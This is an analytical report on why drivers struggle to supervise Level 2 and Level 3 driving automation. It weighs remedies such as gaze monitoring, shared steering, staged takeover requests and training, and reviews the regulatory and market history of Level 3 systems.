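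This limit matters more now that the rules require less holding of the wheel. An amendment listed in the vehicle regulation database GlobalAutoRegs (2024) allows Level 2 systems to skip requests to hold the wheel. Governments adopted further rules in June 2026 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*, 2026). ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) explains that these let the car start manoeuvres such as overtaking without the driver's confirmation. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel on motorways but must keep them on it on other roads. ETSC objects that the main safeguard left is a check that the driver is looking ahead.

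Some officials drafting the rules had the same doubts. According to minutes reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), China's representative asked at a January meeting whether there was evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough. The chair of the drafting group replied that each new version added uses and was not meant to correct safety problems in the last one. This explains why the versions came in sequence, but it is not evidence that the earlier ones were safe enough. Norway welcomed the stronger monitoring in the new version but feared that wider hands-off use would bring these systems too close to automated driving.

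Hands on the wheel were never a good measure of attention, and requiring them had no visible effect on crashes in Volvo's third experiment. The better reason to keep the rule is that drivers with both hands on the wheel can't hold a phone, and holding one is among the things that delay a takeover most.

Some researchers hope to measure readiness more directly, through bodily signals. In *When Context Dominates*, Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026) recorded drivers' heart rate and skin conductance, and used near-infrared light shone through the forehead to measure activity in the front of the brain. Each participant took over from a simulated automated car when faced with two kinds of hazard, a pedestrian and a crashed vehicle, while doing nothing else, holding a conversation or doing a memory task. The kind of hazard affected the takeovers most. Drivers responded faster and more steadily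 to the crash, and made longer and more variable manoeuvres around the pedestrian. The conversation and memory task had smaller effects on driving, and the bodily signals did not follow a consistent pattern across tasks.

This suggests that a monitor that observes only the driver will miss much of what makes a takeover hard. The comparison is imperfect, though, because avoiding a moving person calls for a different manoeuvre from avoiding a stationary car, so a longer manoeuvre does not necessarily mean that the driver was less ready. In addition, conversation and memory tasks mainly occupy the mind, and reading a phone might have had a larger effect.

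Even a fairly accurate readiness detector would raise many false alarms, because most drivers are ready most of the time. Suppose, with invented figures, that drivers are mentally unready 2% of the time, and that the detector recognises 90% of those moments but wrongly flags 10% of the others. In 1,000 moments it would give 18 correct warnings and 98 false ones. About five warnings in six would be false, and drivers would soon learn to ignore them. It would be better for such a detector to trigger a less intrusive response, such as a longer gap to the vehicle ahead.

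### Steering together with the car

Another approach is to leave drivers something to do. With cooperative steering, lane centring stays on while the driver makes small adjustments within the lane, such as moving away from a lorry. In other systems, lane centring stops as soon as the driver steers, and the driver may have to switch it on again.

Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues (2025), in *Design intent gets lost in translation*, surveyed 1,260 owners who regularly used one of four systems:

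| | Lane centring stays on when the driver steers | Lane centring stops |
|---|---|---|
| Allows hands-free driving | Ford BlueCruise | GM Super Cruise |
| Requires hands on the wheel | Nissan ProPILOT Assist | Tesla Autopilot |

In IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024), owners of partially automated cars watched videos filmed from the driver's seat and said what they would do. In one, the road was clear. In another, the car passed a pickup with a trailer whose wheels were touching the lane line, and in a third the pickup had been weaving. Owners of cooperative systems, which allow some manual steering, were 40% less likely than other owners to say they would keep their hands off the wheel while passing the steady pickup, and 48% less likely with the weaving one. There was little difference on the clear road. Owners of cooperative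 systems were also 26 to 36% more likely to say they would steer to one side, depending on the video.

Most owners of each of the four makes believed their system was cooperative, whether or not it was, so their beliefs about the design can't explain the difference. The researchers suggest that people whose system keeps switching off when they steer become reluctant to touch the wheel, without knowing why.

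The percentages are relative. If half of the other owners would have kept their hands off the wheel, a 40% reduction leaves three in ten, but if only one in ten would have, it leaves six in a hundred. (Both starting points are invented.)

These are also stated intentions, which are weaker evidence than observed behaviour. Someone watching a video at home has time to think, knows that the question is about safety, and gives up nothing by choosing the careful answer. Volvo's drivers had been told what they would have to do, and some still failed to do it. Overly optimistic answers alone would not explain the gap between the two groups, since both presumably gave them. A more serious problem is that each cell of the table contains a single make, and people who choose a Ford or a Nissan may be more cautious than people who choose a Tesla or a GM car.

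Drivers seem to stay more involved when they still have to steer, though the evidence from observed behaviour is indirect. According to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, people driving a Volvo S90 with only adaptive cruise control, which left the steering to them, were less likely to become disengaged than when driving manually. With Pilot Assist, which also steers, disengagement went up. However, drivers chose when to use each system and may have picked different roads for each.

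Engineers have taken the idea further with haptic shared control, in which driver and automation steer at the same time through forces on the wheel. In a simple version the automation applies a torque *T* that grows with the difference between the wheel angle that the software has calculated, θ<sub>a</sub>, and the actual angle, θ:

*T* = *K* × (θ<sub>a</sub> − θ)

The greater the stiffness *K*, the harder it is for the driver to override the system. If *K* were 0.2 newton metres per degree, a driver holding the wheel ten degrees away from the calculated angle would have to resist 2 newton metres, which is easy. If *K* were 0.6, the driver would have to resist 6, and many people would give way. (Both values of *K* are invented.) In its assisted-driving tests, Euro NCAP has the car swerve slightly within its lane, as if to avoid a pothole. It gives full marks for steering effort if the effort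 needed is no more than 2.5 newton metres, and no marks for the system's response if it is 5 or more.

In *Sharing Control with Haptics*, a 2012 simulator study of 42 drivers, Mulder, Abbink and Boer found that haptic guidance reduced peak errors in bends by 11% and steering reversals by 16%. Full automation reduced peak errors by 35% but left drivers only to supervise, whereas haptic guidance kept them involved.

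Drivers can also come to depend on guidance. In 2015, Petermeijer, Abbink and de Winter unexpectedly switched it off near the end of each drive in another simulator. Drivers who had received continuous guidance briefly steered worse. Those whose guidance had acted only when the car strayed more than half a metre from the centre showed no such after-effect. However, continuous guidance had kept the car better centred, and drivers had liked it more.

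The main doubt about both kinds of shared steering is whether drivers who are busy steering notice other failures. Most of the drivers who crashed under Volvo's hands-on rule were holding the wheel, so holding it is not enough to prevent a crash. But they were not steering, so the experiment did not test shared control. Nobody seems to have compared drivers using a cooperative system with drivers whose system stops when they steer, with both groups meeting the same bag on the road after half an hour.

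### Handing the driving back on purpose

If people lose track of a task they only watch, returning it to them from time to time might restore their attention. The classic experiment is *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems* (1996) by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy. Participants in a flight simulator steered and managed fuel by hand over three half-hour sessions, while a computer managed the engine gauges and sometimes failed to correct a fault. For the first 40 minutes, every group was poor at spotting these failures. Some participants then managed the gauges by hand for ten minutes before the computer took over again. Afterwards, they caught significantly more failures than participants whose gauges had stayed automated.

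One version of the scheme gave the task back to everybody at that point. Another, which also worked, gave it back only to people who had been monitoring badly. The second version is attractive for cars because it would never interrupt attentive drivers.

The result supports the mechanism, but the setting was very different from a car. The gauges were one of three tasks, so participants were never idle, and failures were far more common than on a modern Level 2 system. A ten-minute spell of manual driving would also take up a third of the motorway stretch in the forty-minute trip.

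Each return to manual driving is itself a takeover and carries the same risks. In a simulator study at the University of Leeds, *Transition to Manual* (2014), Merat, Jamson and colleagues switched the automation off either at regular intervals or whenever the driver had looked away from the road for a certain time. Drivers watched the road more steadily and steered better when the handover was regular and therefore predictable. Either way, they needed 35 to 40 seconds to settle the car in its lane. Handing back control when a driver is distracted is therefore a poor way to restore attention, and planned returns are best made on quiet, straight stretches.

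The Leeds experiment tested how drivers resume control, but not whether a spell of manual driving makes them better supervisors later. The 1996 study addressed that question, which still needs a proper test in cars. Drivers of hands-free systems already get frequent small interruptions. In road tests in heavy traffic, AAA's *Active Driving Assistance System ADA Traffic Jam Evaluation* (2025) found that such systems prompted drivers to put their hands on the wheel once every 15.3 minutes on average. But briefly putting a hand on the wheel involves much less than driving for ten minutes, and may not have the same effect.

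### Signals before the takeover

A car could also tell the driver when to pay more attention. In 2013 Helldin and colleagues had 59 Swedish drivers use an automated car in simulated snow. About half saw a continuous display of how well the car could cope. When the car could no longer drive safely, the drivers with the display took over faster on average than the others, although they spent more time looking away from the road. They also trusted the car less. The display seems to have helped them choose when to look, which is better than looking all the time or not at all.

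A display of this kind works only if the software can estimate its own uncertainty. That is easier in snow, because the camera image visibly gets worse. In the San Antonio Ford, the display would have shown nothing, because the car detected no hazard. Wang and Zhou found similar misses in their road data. Drivers who rely on the display may be even less prepared for such failures, because a reassuring display gives them another reason to look away.

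A takeover request can also be given in two stages. In *Beyond Mere Take-Over Requests* (2019), Lu, Zhang and colleagues asked 41 people in a simulator to look at the road 12 seconds before the car reached a zebra crossing. If pedestrians were crossing, the takeover request followed seven seconds later. On another drive, the same people got only the takeover request, five seconds before a potential collision. With the two-stage request, they looked up at the first signal, responded faster to the takeover request and kept a larger safety margin. They also reported less workload and more trust.

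Part of this benefit came from the extra time, because the staged version warned people seven seconds earlier. To isolate the effect of staging, an experiment would have to compare it with a single takeover request 12 seconds ahead. In practice, though, staging makes the earlier warning possible, because a car can reasonably prompt a glance at every crossing but can't hand over the driving each time.

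On a final drive, the car signaled drivers to pay attention but never issued the takeover request. Drivers reacted later and came closer to the pedestrians because they had learned to expect a second signal after the first. Volvo's drivers made the same mistake when they waited for the car to brake.

Simpler signals could at least reduce mode confusion. AAA recommends more noticeable alerts when a function switches off, so that drivers know what is still active. Euro NCAP gives points for a sound or vibration when the level of assistance drops. Azimi and colleagues cite research in which drivers generally responded faster and more reliably to takeover requests that combined sound, light and vibration than to those that used a single kind of signal.

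### Teaching drivers

UNECE already requires manufacturers to provide free information on what their systems can do, where the limits are and how the systems respond at those limits, in language that a layperson can understand. UNECE acknowledges in the regulation that nobody can guarantee that drivers read this information. The information is also useful only if it is complete. A careful reader of the Ford manual would not have found out that the cruise control does not respond to stationary vehicles when the car is travelling above 65 mph.

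Takeover training aims to teach drivers a routine rather than knowledge. In a 2020 report for the RAC Foundation, a British motoring research charity, Shaw, Large and Burnett of the University of Nottingham proposed a routine called CHAT ("check, assess and takeover"). The driver checks the surroundings and mirrors, assesses the situation, and only then takes the controls. In a simulator, people who had practised the routine looked around more before taking over than those who had studied a written guide. CHAT is meant to stop drivers from going straight from the chime to the steering wheel and skipping the takeover steps in between.

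Going through a checklist first makes sense when a driver has ten seconds to spare. But if a tyre bursts or a Level 2 car drifts out of its lane, the driver has to act at once, and a habit of checking first could cause a dangerous delay. Training would have to teach drivers to tell the two situations apart, even when they have just looked up from something else.

What drivers remember later matters more than what they can do on the day of training. In a 2013 study by Beggiato and Krems, drivers read different descriptions of adaptive cruise control and then used it in a simulator three times over six weeks. They tended to forget limitations they had read about but not encountered. This is a serious problem for training in rare failures, because drivers of a reliable car seldom encounter anything that reminds them of what they learned.

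The Volvo experiments come closest to testing training after a delay, because most people in the third experiment had taken their class at least a day earlier. In that experiment, 27% of the people who encountered the rubbish bag hit it, compared with 31% in the second experiment, where people had only a manual. The groups are too small to rule out a benefit, and the experiments differed in other ways, but a large benefit would probably have shown up.

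Adding automation to the driving test would reach new drivers but not the millions who already have a licence. UNECE mentions reassessing existing drivers and setting a common standard for displays and controls as possible directions. The standard may be more practical, because it would help anyone who borrows or rents an unfamiliar car. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, FIA warns regulators not to underestimate what supervision demands and promises that its motoring clubs will teach drivers about the limits of automation. Voluntary courses, however, are likely to attract drivers who are already careful.

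### Which remedies have the best evidence?

Attention reminders based on the driver's gaze have the strongest evidence, because they are the only remedy to which researchers have seen people in real cars respond as intended, both on a track and on public roads. Studies have shown that the reminders change where people look, but not that they prevent crashes.

In experiments that measured actual takeovers, drivers did better with staged takeover requests and uncertainty displays. But the experiments took place in simulators, with failures that the software could predict.

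Shared steering ranks third. Haptic guidance clearly improves steering in simulators, and the adaptive cruise control data suggest that people who steer stay more engaged. The claim that cooperative steering makes drivers more ready to intervene is based mainly on one survey that asked people about their intentions.

Training is fourth. In the short term, it can change what drivers know and how they look around, but the evidence on how much they forget is discouraging, and Volvo's class did not obviously reduce crashes.

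Planned returns to manual driving rank last for cars because nobody has properly tested them there. A good controlled experiment outside cars supports them, though, and a road or simulator trial could quickly raise their ranking.

A manufacturer can combine all five, and the best reason to do so is that they fail in different ways. A gaze reminder doesn't help a driver who is daydreaming while looking at the road, but having to steer through a bend may make daydreaming harder.

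### The cost in comfort

The main objection to designs that demand more of drivers is that people buy these systems to do less. About 70% of the Tesla users interviewed by Nordhoff's team mentioned that the system reduced their mental and physical work. If a car keeps reminding them to pay attention, makes them steer and regularly returns control to them, they lose much of what they paid for and may switch the system off or choose a less strict brand next time.

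Some remedies reduce comfort only slightly. Drivers with haptic guidance made fewer steering corrections than drivers without it. Helldin's uncertainty display let people look away more, and people preferred takeover requests made in stages to sudden ones. Planned manual driving reduces comfort the most, which is another reason to limit it to drivers who have stopped paying attention.

Buyers may also mind safeguards less than the objection implies. In the survey described in IIHS's *Consumers want safeguards with partial automation*, drivers seemed to prefer features that keep them engaged. But stated preferences have the same weakness as stated intentions. Ford's claim of a billion hands-free miles suggests that people who have a hands-free system use it a great deal. To guard against annoyance, Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026) allows a car to lose its points for monitoring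 if road tests reveal serious problems with driver acceptance.

If an irritated driver switches the system off, safety may suffer little. Studies of insurance claims and police reports have found no clear safety benefit from partial automation, and automatic emergency braking, which does prevent crashes, works without it. The more serious risk is that buyers will move to laxer brands, because any manufacturer that becomes stricter on its own could then lose sales. This is a good argument for a common legal minimum such as Regulation 171, which ratings cannot replace.

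The objection is strongest for drivers who would supervise properly. Level 2 steers and controls speed for them, but participants in Greenlee's simulator study found the remaining task, monitoring, difficult and stressful. If supervising the car is as tiring as driving it, better reminders won't make the system worth having, and these drivers will get real relief only if they have less to supervise.

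## Can the system be made to ask less of drivers?

Reminders, shared steering and training help drivers do the same job better. Manufacturers can instead ask less of them by automating different tasks, giving them more time, building cars that can stop without them, or designing cars that need no driver. Each option shifts work from the driver to the car or to another person, which costs money. When Mercedes-Benz and BMW withdrew their Level 3 systems in 2026, they gave cost as one of the main reasons.

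### Automating what people do badly

Heikoop and colleagues propose reversing the order of automation, starting with parallel parking and backing up, then adding progressively easier tasks at higher levels. Drivers would keep steering and braking on the open road, so those skills would stay in use. A failure would also matter less, because a car whose automation fails halfway into a parking space can stand still. But the researchers concede that the tasks people find difficult are also difficult for engineers to automate.

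The paradox has largely disappeared for parking. In tests published in 2015, AAA found that self-parking systems hit the kerb 81% less often than drivers with a reversing camera and needed 47% fewer manoeuvres. In late 2022, German regulators allowed some Mercedes cars to park themselves with nobody inside at a Stuttgart Airport garage equipped with sensors. Private cars therefore reached Level 4 in a car park long before they could on a motorway.

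How hard a driving task is for people is a poor guide to how hard it is for software. People find parking hard because they can't see the corners of the car and have to plan a path backwards. Sensors and geometry solve both problems, and at walking pace the car can stop whenever the system's confidence is low. By contrast, at the crash scene in minute 25 of the earlier trip, most drivers who are already watching the road can follow a police officer's wave without much thought, but this is difficult for software.

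A stronger objection to starting with parking is that bad parking mostly causes minor damage. If the aim is to save lives, the order in which tasks are automated should depend on which human errors do the most harm. Automatic emergency braking should then come before automated parking, because failing to brake for a stopped car is far more harmful than parking badly. Emergency braking also reverses the roles that Bainbridge criticised, since the person drives and the system monitors, which it can do without getting bored.

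Emergency braking has a much better record than partial automation. In the IIHS comparison of Nissan Rogues, the clear benefit came from collision warning and emergency braking. In earlier IIHS research, cars with automatic reverse braking, a camera and parking sensors had 78% fewer police-reported reversing crashes.

An invented example shows why the division of roles matters. Suppose a person driving by hand fails to react to one stopped car in 10,000, and emergency braking prevents half of the resulting crashes. One encounter in 20,000 then ends in a crash. A Level 2 system that fails to detect one stopped car in 1,000 can match this rate only if its driver avoids 95% of the cars it misses. In Volvo's track experiments, drivers avoided the obstacle 72% of the time. In both designs a crash requires two failures, one by the person and one by the machine, but emergency braking acts so rarely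 that drivers have little chance to start relying on it.

Emergency braking addresses the consequences of human limits, but drivers still do all the driving, which is the work that buyers of automation want to escape.

### Naming levels after the person's job

Heikoop's team also want a new set of levels, organised around the human and tested in experiments. They leave defining those levels to future research, and others have tried to do so.

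In a 2019 critique, Toshiyuki Inagaki and Thomas Sheridan, specialists in human–machine systems, objected that SAE International's definition of Level 3 assumes the driver will respond appropriately to a takeover request, which no designer can guarantee. They examined alternatives in which the car acts if the driver doesn't, so that the definition would also cover failed takeovers.

Simpler schemes describe what a person may do with their hands and eyes. In 2023 Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driver-assistance technology, proposed four classes: eyes-on and hands-on, eyes-on and hands-off, eyes-off, and no driver. Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute uses three terms when addressing the public, "assisted", "automated" and "autonomous". Carmakers have partly adopted such language. BMW calls its newest motorway assistant "hands-off, eyes-on", and General Motors calls its next system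 "eyes-off".

Manufacturers and analysts also use the terms "Level 2+" and "Level 2++", which are not SAE levels. The plus signs stand for extra features, such as automatic lane changes or stopping at traffic lights. These features don't change the driver's duty, so a scheme based on the human's role would put all these cars in the eyes-on classes. That would be clearer for a buyer who takes "2++" to mean "nearly 3".

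The term "eyes-off" doesn't make clear whether drivers may sleep. In the Associated Press' *From ‘Hands-Free’ to ‘Eyes-Off’* (2026), a GM executive says that drivers will be able to look at a phone or laptop, take a meeting or watch a film. He doesn't mention sleeping, and whether the driver may sleep is the main difference between the driver's role at Level 3 and at Level 4. Someone watching a film after a long day could easily fall asleep without meaning to.

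Renaming the levels to describe the driver's task can make the requirement testable, though it does not reduce what a design requires. "Conditional automation" describes the machine, so it gives drivers nothing to pass or fail. If the level were instead called "Read if you like, but be driving within ten seconds", a regulator could demand that, say, 99 in 100 ordinary drivers manage this before a manufacturer may sell a car that depends on it.

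### Time budgets that fit the driver

A car could also make the job easier by giving slower drivers more time. Liang and colleagues developed a rule for this from their Delft simulator study, in which drivers always had seven seconds' warning before the hazard. After each takeover, drivers used a slider to show how much more or less time they would have liked, up to ten seconds either way. The researchers added the answer to seven to get the preferred budget, then subtracted the driver's actual takeover time to get the preferred takeover buffer, which is the time a driver wants between first taking control and reaching the hazard.

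Nobody crashed, but drivers generally wanted more than seven seconds. Their preferred buffer varied surprisingly little. Its median was 6.35 seconds when they had taken over quickly and 5.30 seconds when they had taken three seconds or more. The researchers suggest that the quick drivers had rushed and wanted a little extra time to make up for it. From these figures they built a rule for the time budget *B*, given a predicted takeover time *T*:

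- *B* = *T* + 6.35 seconds if *T* is three seconds or less
- *B* = *T* + 5.30 seconds if *T* is more than three seconds

They also fitted a straight line to the preferred budgets, *B* = 0.86 × *T* + 6.14. The two methods give similar results:

| Predicted takeover time | Budget under the rule | Budget from the straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 s | 8.35 s | 7.86 s |
| 3.0 s | 9.35 s | 8.72 s |
| 3.1 s | 8.40 s | 8.81 s |
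| 4.0 s | 9.30 s | 9.58 s |
| 6.0 s | 11.30 s | 11.30 s |

The rule has an odd step, where a driver the car predicts will need 3.1 seconds gets almost a second less time than one it predicts will need 3.0. The straight line avoids this and would probably be better for a real car.

On average, the rule came 13% closer than a fixed seven-second budget to the time drivers said they wanted. This is weak evidence for adapting the budget, because most drivers wanted more than seven seconds and a longer fixed budget would also have come closer. A fairer test would compare the rule with the best fixed budget. Liang's team also checked the rule against the same drives they had used to set its two buffers. They seem to have used measured takeover times, whereas a car would have to predict them. They acknowledge that no driver has yet experienced the adaptive budget, and they intend it mainly for non-urgent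 situations.

A constant buffer also protects slow drivers less than quick ones. Suppose actual takeover times vary around the predicted time as in the earlier lognormal example, with σ = 0.5. If the car predicts 3 seconds, the rule allows 9.35 seconds, and about 1% of drivers will be too late. If it predicts 6 seconds, the rule allows 11.30 seconds, and about 10% will be too late. To give both the same protection, the car would have to allow the slower driver nearly 19 seconds. The spread might be narrower for a car with plenty of data on its owner, but the margin should still grow with the predicted time.

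In cars approved under UN Regulation 157, the system already waits at least ten seconds in most cases after a takeover request before it starts to stop. The Delft rule gives more time than that only when the predicted takeover time exceeds 4.7 seconds, so adapting the wait to the driver would matter mostly for people absorbed in another task. For a planned exit, the car can issue the request earlier. For an unexpected crash scene, each additional second at 130 km/h requires the sensors to detect the hazard 36 metres farther away. If they can't, the car has to gain time another way, for instance by driving more slowly while the driver is absorbed in a book.

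GM is collecting the kind of data needed for such predictions. Hundreds of volunteers have sat in real cars inside its simulator, and some play Candy Crush, a phone game, because it holds their attention well. According to the Associated Press, GM measures how many seconds people take to regain full control and checks that they leave the car alone when it can handle the situation. The second check is useful because a driver who grabs the wheel unnecessarily can turn a manageable situation into one that nobody is ready for.

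### Letting the car stop by itself

Some drivers won't respond however long the time budget is, so a car that doesn't depend on them has to reach a safe state alone. A narrow operational design domain makes this much easier, because a car that stops in a slow queue on a dry day is doing what the cars around it do. According to SlashGear's *We Tried Mercedes' Self-Driving Electric Car That You Can Buy Today*, Mercedes's Level 3 system, Drive Pilot, worked only in daylight and good weather on motorways that the company had mapped. Sensors in the wheel arches detected water on the road. BMW's system did not work at roadworks or toll plazas, or in rain or wintry conditions below 3°C, according to BMWBlog's *BMW Explains Why It’s Dropping Level 3 Self-Driving Tech* (2026).

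Drive Pilot's request to take over was hard to miss. A Good Morning America reporter described flashing red lights, beeping that grew louder and a tug on the seat belt.

Narrow limits reduce the number of difficult surprises but increase the number of handovers. The driver has to take over whenever the traffic queue speeds up or it starts to rain. Most of these takeovers are easy, but they are annoying. The market research firm S&P Global (2026) lists regular deactivation among the reasons early Level 3 systems disappointed customers.

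A Level 3 car also needs duplicate hardware. At Level 2, the driver is supposed to be watching and can act at once if the power steering fails. At Level 3, the driver may be reading, so the car has to keep steering and braking by itself until the driver takes over. WardsAuto reports that turning Mercedes's newest Level 2 system into a Level 3 system would mainly require fully redundant steering, braking and power.

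A Level 3 car that stops in its lane may be in danger, even if its manufacturer considers this a safe state. The man who died in San Antonio was sitting in a stationary car in a motorway lane at night, and the Level 3 car's occupants are in much the same position, although with hazard lights on. The car behind may be using another manufacturer's Level 2 system, whose cruise control, like that of the San Antonio Ford, is designed to ignore stationary vehicles at motorway speeds.

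How much this matters depends on how often it happens. In the earlier example, a driver with 450 takeover requests a year missed the ten-second limit about four times. Suppose that 100,000 people own such cars and that one stop in 100,000 leads to a death. The stops would then kill four people a year. If each car covers 22,500 kilometres a year with the system on, and people driving by hand on the same roads would have had three fatal crashes per billion kilometres, the fleet would otherwise have had about seven. Even a system that made no other mistakes would lose more than half its benefit through its own stops. At 70 stops a year for each car, it would be far more dangerous than driving by hand. (Apart from the ten-second limit, these figures are invented.)

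Stopping in the lane is acceptable as a rare last resort but not as a routine substitute for a takeover. Leaving the lane first is much safer. Jacobs reports in *General Motors to launch eyes-off self-driving Cadillac Escalade IQ* that GM's planned system will look for a safe place to stop if the driver doesn't respond. If it could do that reliably everywhere it operates, it would meet SAE's main condition for Level 4, whatever GM calls it. Sterling Anderson, who is in charge of the project, helped build Tesla's Autopilot and now argues that expecting drivers to be ready at a moment's notice has not worked.

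### Google's commuters

Google reached a similar conclusion more than a decade earlier. In 2012 it lent self-driving cars to employees outside the project for their motorway commutes. It told them that the technology was at an early stage, they had to watch the road constantly, and cameras would record them. The company later recounted that one employee turned round at 65 mph to search the back seat for a way to charge a phone. Google gave up on systems that share the driving with a person and in 2014 presented a small prototype with no steering wheel or pedals. The project later became Waymo, which opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020.

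This trial tested Level 2 behaviour, since Google had told the employees to supervise the car, and they didn't. At Level 3, a person may look for a charger as long as they respond to a request to take over. People often cite the trial as a reason to skip Level 3, but that argument also assumes that someone who has stopped watching can't take over in time. That depends on how much time the car gives them and on what it does if they don't respond.

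The evidence is also thin. Google described a few striking lapses but didn't publish how often they happened, and the story supports the strategy the company later followed. Still, the employees knew about the cameras, which should have made them more careful than ordinary owners, and the filmed commuters in IIHS's Volvo study behaved in a broadly similar way.

Skipping Level 3 removes the need for a driver to take over on request, but it makes the engineering much harder because the car has to handle everything in its domain without help. This approach suits a taxi company, which can choose the streets it serves. A private owner also wants to travel outside the domain, and so still has to drive for part of the journey.

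### Supervision by remote staff

Driverless taxis still rely on human help. In remote assistance, a car that cannot determine how to proceed can send a request to an employee in a control centre, who looks at the camera images and, for example, confirms that the car may drive round a parked lorry. In remote driving, the employee steers and brakes over a mobile connection.

Remote driving is harder than remote assistance. The driver can't feel the car move, and the pictures arrive late. With a delay of 0.2 seconds, a car at 50 km/h has travelled nearly three metres before the driver sees where it was. Remote assistance avoids most of these problems because the car keeps control of its movements and can usually wait for an answer. It also requires little vigilance, since the employee responds to calls instead of watching for rare mistakes. But each call is a kind of takeover, because the employee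 has to make sense of an unfamiliar street without having seen what led up to the call, often several times an hour.

In 2023 Cruise, then GM's robotaxi company, said that its cars were receiving remote assistance 2 to 4% of the time. At 3%, one employee could in theory serve 33 cars, but only if the cars took turns. If calls arrive independently and one employee looks after 20 cars, two or more will need help at once about 12% of the time. Pooling helps. With ten employees for 200 cars, more than ten cars will need help about 4% of the time. (The staffing figures are invented.)

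However, calls for help do not always arrive independently, because an event that makes one car call tends to make others call at the same time. During a large power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many of Waymo's cars stopped at dark traffic lights. The company said that its cars could treat such junctions as four-way stops but sometimes requested confirmation from staff, and that the outage had caused a sudden peak in these requests.

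Employees have advantages over private drivers because a company can select and train them, limit their shifts and take away their phones. The crash in Tempe, where a paid safety driver was looking at her phone, shows that these measures need enforcing. For a private car, remote assistance could work in minute 25 of the trip, when traffic is crawling at the scene of a crash and the car can wait behind the van in front. It would be little use if the lane lines disappeared at 130 km/h, because the car couldn't wait safely and a remote operator might not answer within a few seconds.

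### How Level 3 fared on the market

Mercedes's Drive Pilot met the international requirements for Level 3 in December 2021 and went on sale in Germany in May 2022, according to Auto.cz's *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz*. It worked in heavy traffic at up to 60 km/h, and later at up to 95 km/h. The American version was limited to 40 mph (64 km/h) and worked only in California and Nevada. BMW sold its Personal Pilot L3 from 2024 to mid-2026, only in the 7 Series and only for use in Germany, according to Auto.cz's *BMW udělalo krok zpět od autonomní jízdy levelu 3*. Stellantis, which owns Peugeot and Fiat, shelved its own system in 2025.

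Mercedes paused Drive Pilot in January 2026 because production costs were high and demand was low, according to trend's *Mercedes bremst laut "Handelsblatt" beim autonomen Fahren*. BMW confirmed its withdrawal in March, saying that "the demand for this was not at a stage where we could be profitable". Neither company said drivers had failed to take over, so the withdrawals do not confirm the Delft argument.

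The high cost and the weak demand were both partly linked to drivers' delay in taking over, though. Part of the cost was for redundant hardware, which a Level 3 car needs because its driver can't take over instantly. The low speed limits, which contributed to the weak demand, also made it easier to cope with a driver who responds late. The manufacturers did not say that people were poor fallback drivers, but they had spent money designing around the problem, and customers would not pay enough to cover that cost.

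BMW's customers could compare the Level 3 system with its Level 2 replacement, which electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* describes:

| | Level 3: Personal Pilot L3 | Level 2: Motorway Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Top speed | 60 km/h | 130 km/h |
| Price in Germany | About €5,100 to €6,000 | €1,450, including a city assistant |
| Hands | Off the wheel | Off the wheel |
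| Eyes | May leave the road | Must stay on the road |

Buyers of the Level 3 system were paying about four times as much for the right to look away in slow queues. The limits that make Level 3 easier for drivers to use safely also make it poor value. Fortune (2024) gives the price of Drive Pilot in the United States as $2,500 a year. An owner who spent 20 minutes in a suitable queue on each of 220 working days could look away for about 73 hours a year, at $34 an hour. With only five minutes a day, the price would be about $136 an hour.

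Sam Abuelsamid, an analyst quoted by the Associated Press, expects people to pay more for eyes-off systems because they give drivers some of their time back. Several companies are therefore planning systems for motorway speeds in 2028, including GM, which plans to offer one in the electric Cadillac Escalade IQ. Ford has also announced a Level 3 system for that year, at extra cost. Abuelsamid warns that American carmakers have to seek approval state by state, so it isn't clear where GM's customers will be able to use its system.

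Level 3 may arrive sooner in China. In December 2025 the country approved two Level 3 saloons, a Changan limited to 50 km/h on certain expressways in Chongqing and an Arcfox limited to 80 km/h on three routes in Beijing, according to UA.News' *Volkswagen receives China permit to test Level 3 system*. Volkswagen has a permit to test its system on roads in Hefei, but not to sell cars with it. Global Times' *Volkswagen secures L3 testing permit as China-Germany auto innovation co-op grows* reports that the 2025 approvals were conditional and that Volkswagen wants to deliver its first Level 3 functions as early as the second half of 2027.

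Accounts of Mercedes's plans differ. In November 2026 its technology chief, Jörg Burzer, suggested that the company had been too early with Level 3. Perez, in *Mercedes Was 'Too Early' On Hands-Free Driving*, writes that Mercedes intends to skip Level 3 and aim for Level 4, which Burzer does not expect in a production car until after 2030. But the head of the company's driver-assistance development said in June that it was not giving up on Level 3, as Auto.cz points out, and Mercedes has been working on a version for speeds of up to 130 km/h, though it has published no date for it. Level 4 seems to be the next big goal, with a second attempt at Level 3 still possible.

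### Why better Level 2 systems can mean more monitoring

For now, both German companies are putting their effort into Level 2. According to CNA's *Mercedes gets German approval for assisted point-to-point driving*, Mercedes said on 20 November 2026 that it was the first carmaker to get German approval for assisted driving from one address to another. The system changes lanes, turns at junctions and responds to traffic lights while the driver watches. It should be widely available in Germany in the first half of 2027. S&P Global expects sales of such advanced Level 2 systems to grow much faster than sales of Level 3 until 2030.

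This changes the driver's job in the forty-minute trip. Suppose that ten of the thirty motorway minutes are in a slow queue.

| Systems in the car | Drives by hand | Watches the system | May look away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 3 for queues only | 30 min | 0 min | 10 min |
| Level 3 for queues, Level 2 for the rest of the motorway | 10 min | 20 min | 10 min |
| Level 2 for the motorway | 10 min | 30 min | 0 min |
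| Level 2 from door to door | 0 min | 40 min | 0 min |

Dropping Level 3 adds ten minutes of monitoring for someone who already uses Level 2 on the rest of the motorway. Extending Level 2 to local roads adds another ten. Monitoring is more demanding on local roads, because the driver has to check whether the car has detected each cyclist, pedestrian and red light. Motorway hazards are simpler, but speeds are higher. A car at 130 km/h has nearly five times the kinetic energy of one at 60 km/h, the limit for BMW's Level 3 system.

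The Level 2 driver's task is easier in one respect, because someone who is already watching the road never has to look up from a book and understand a crash scene in ten seconds. New systems also check attention more closely than older ones did. BMWBlog reports that BMW's iX3 won't move off at a green light if its camera detects that the driver isn't watching. But this check works when the car is stopped, and supervising is hardest when the car is moving and seems to be driving well.

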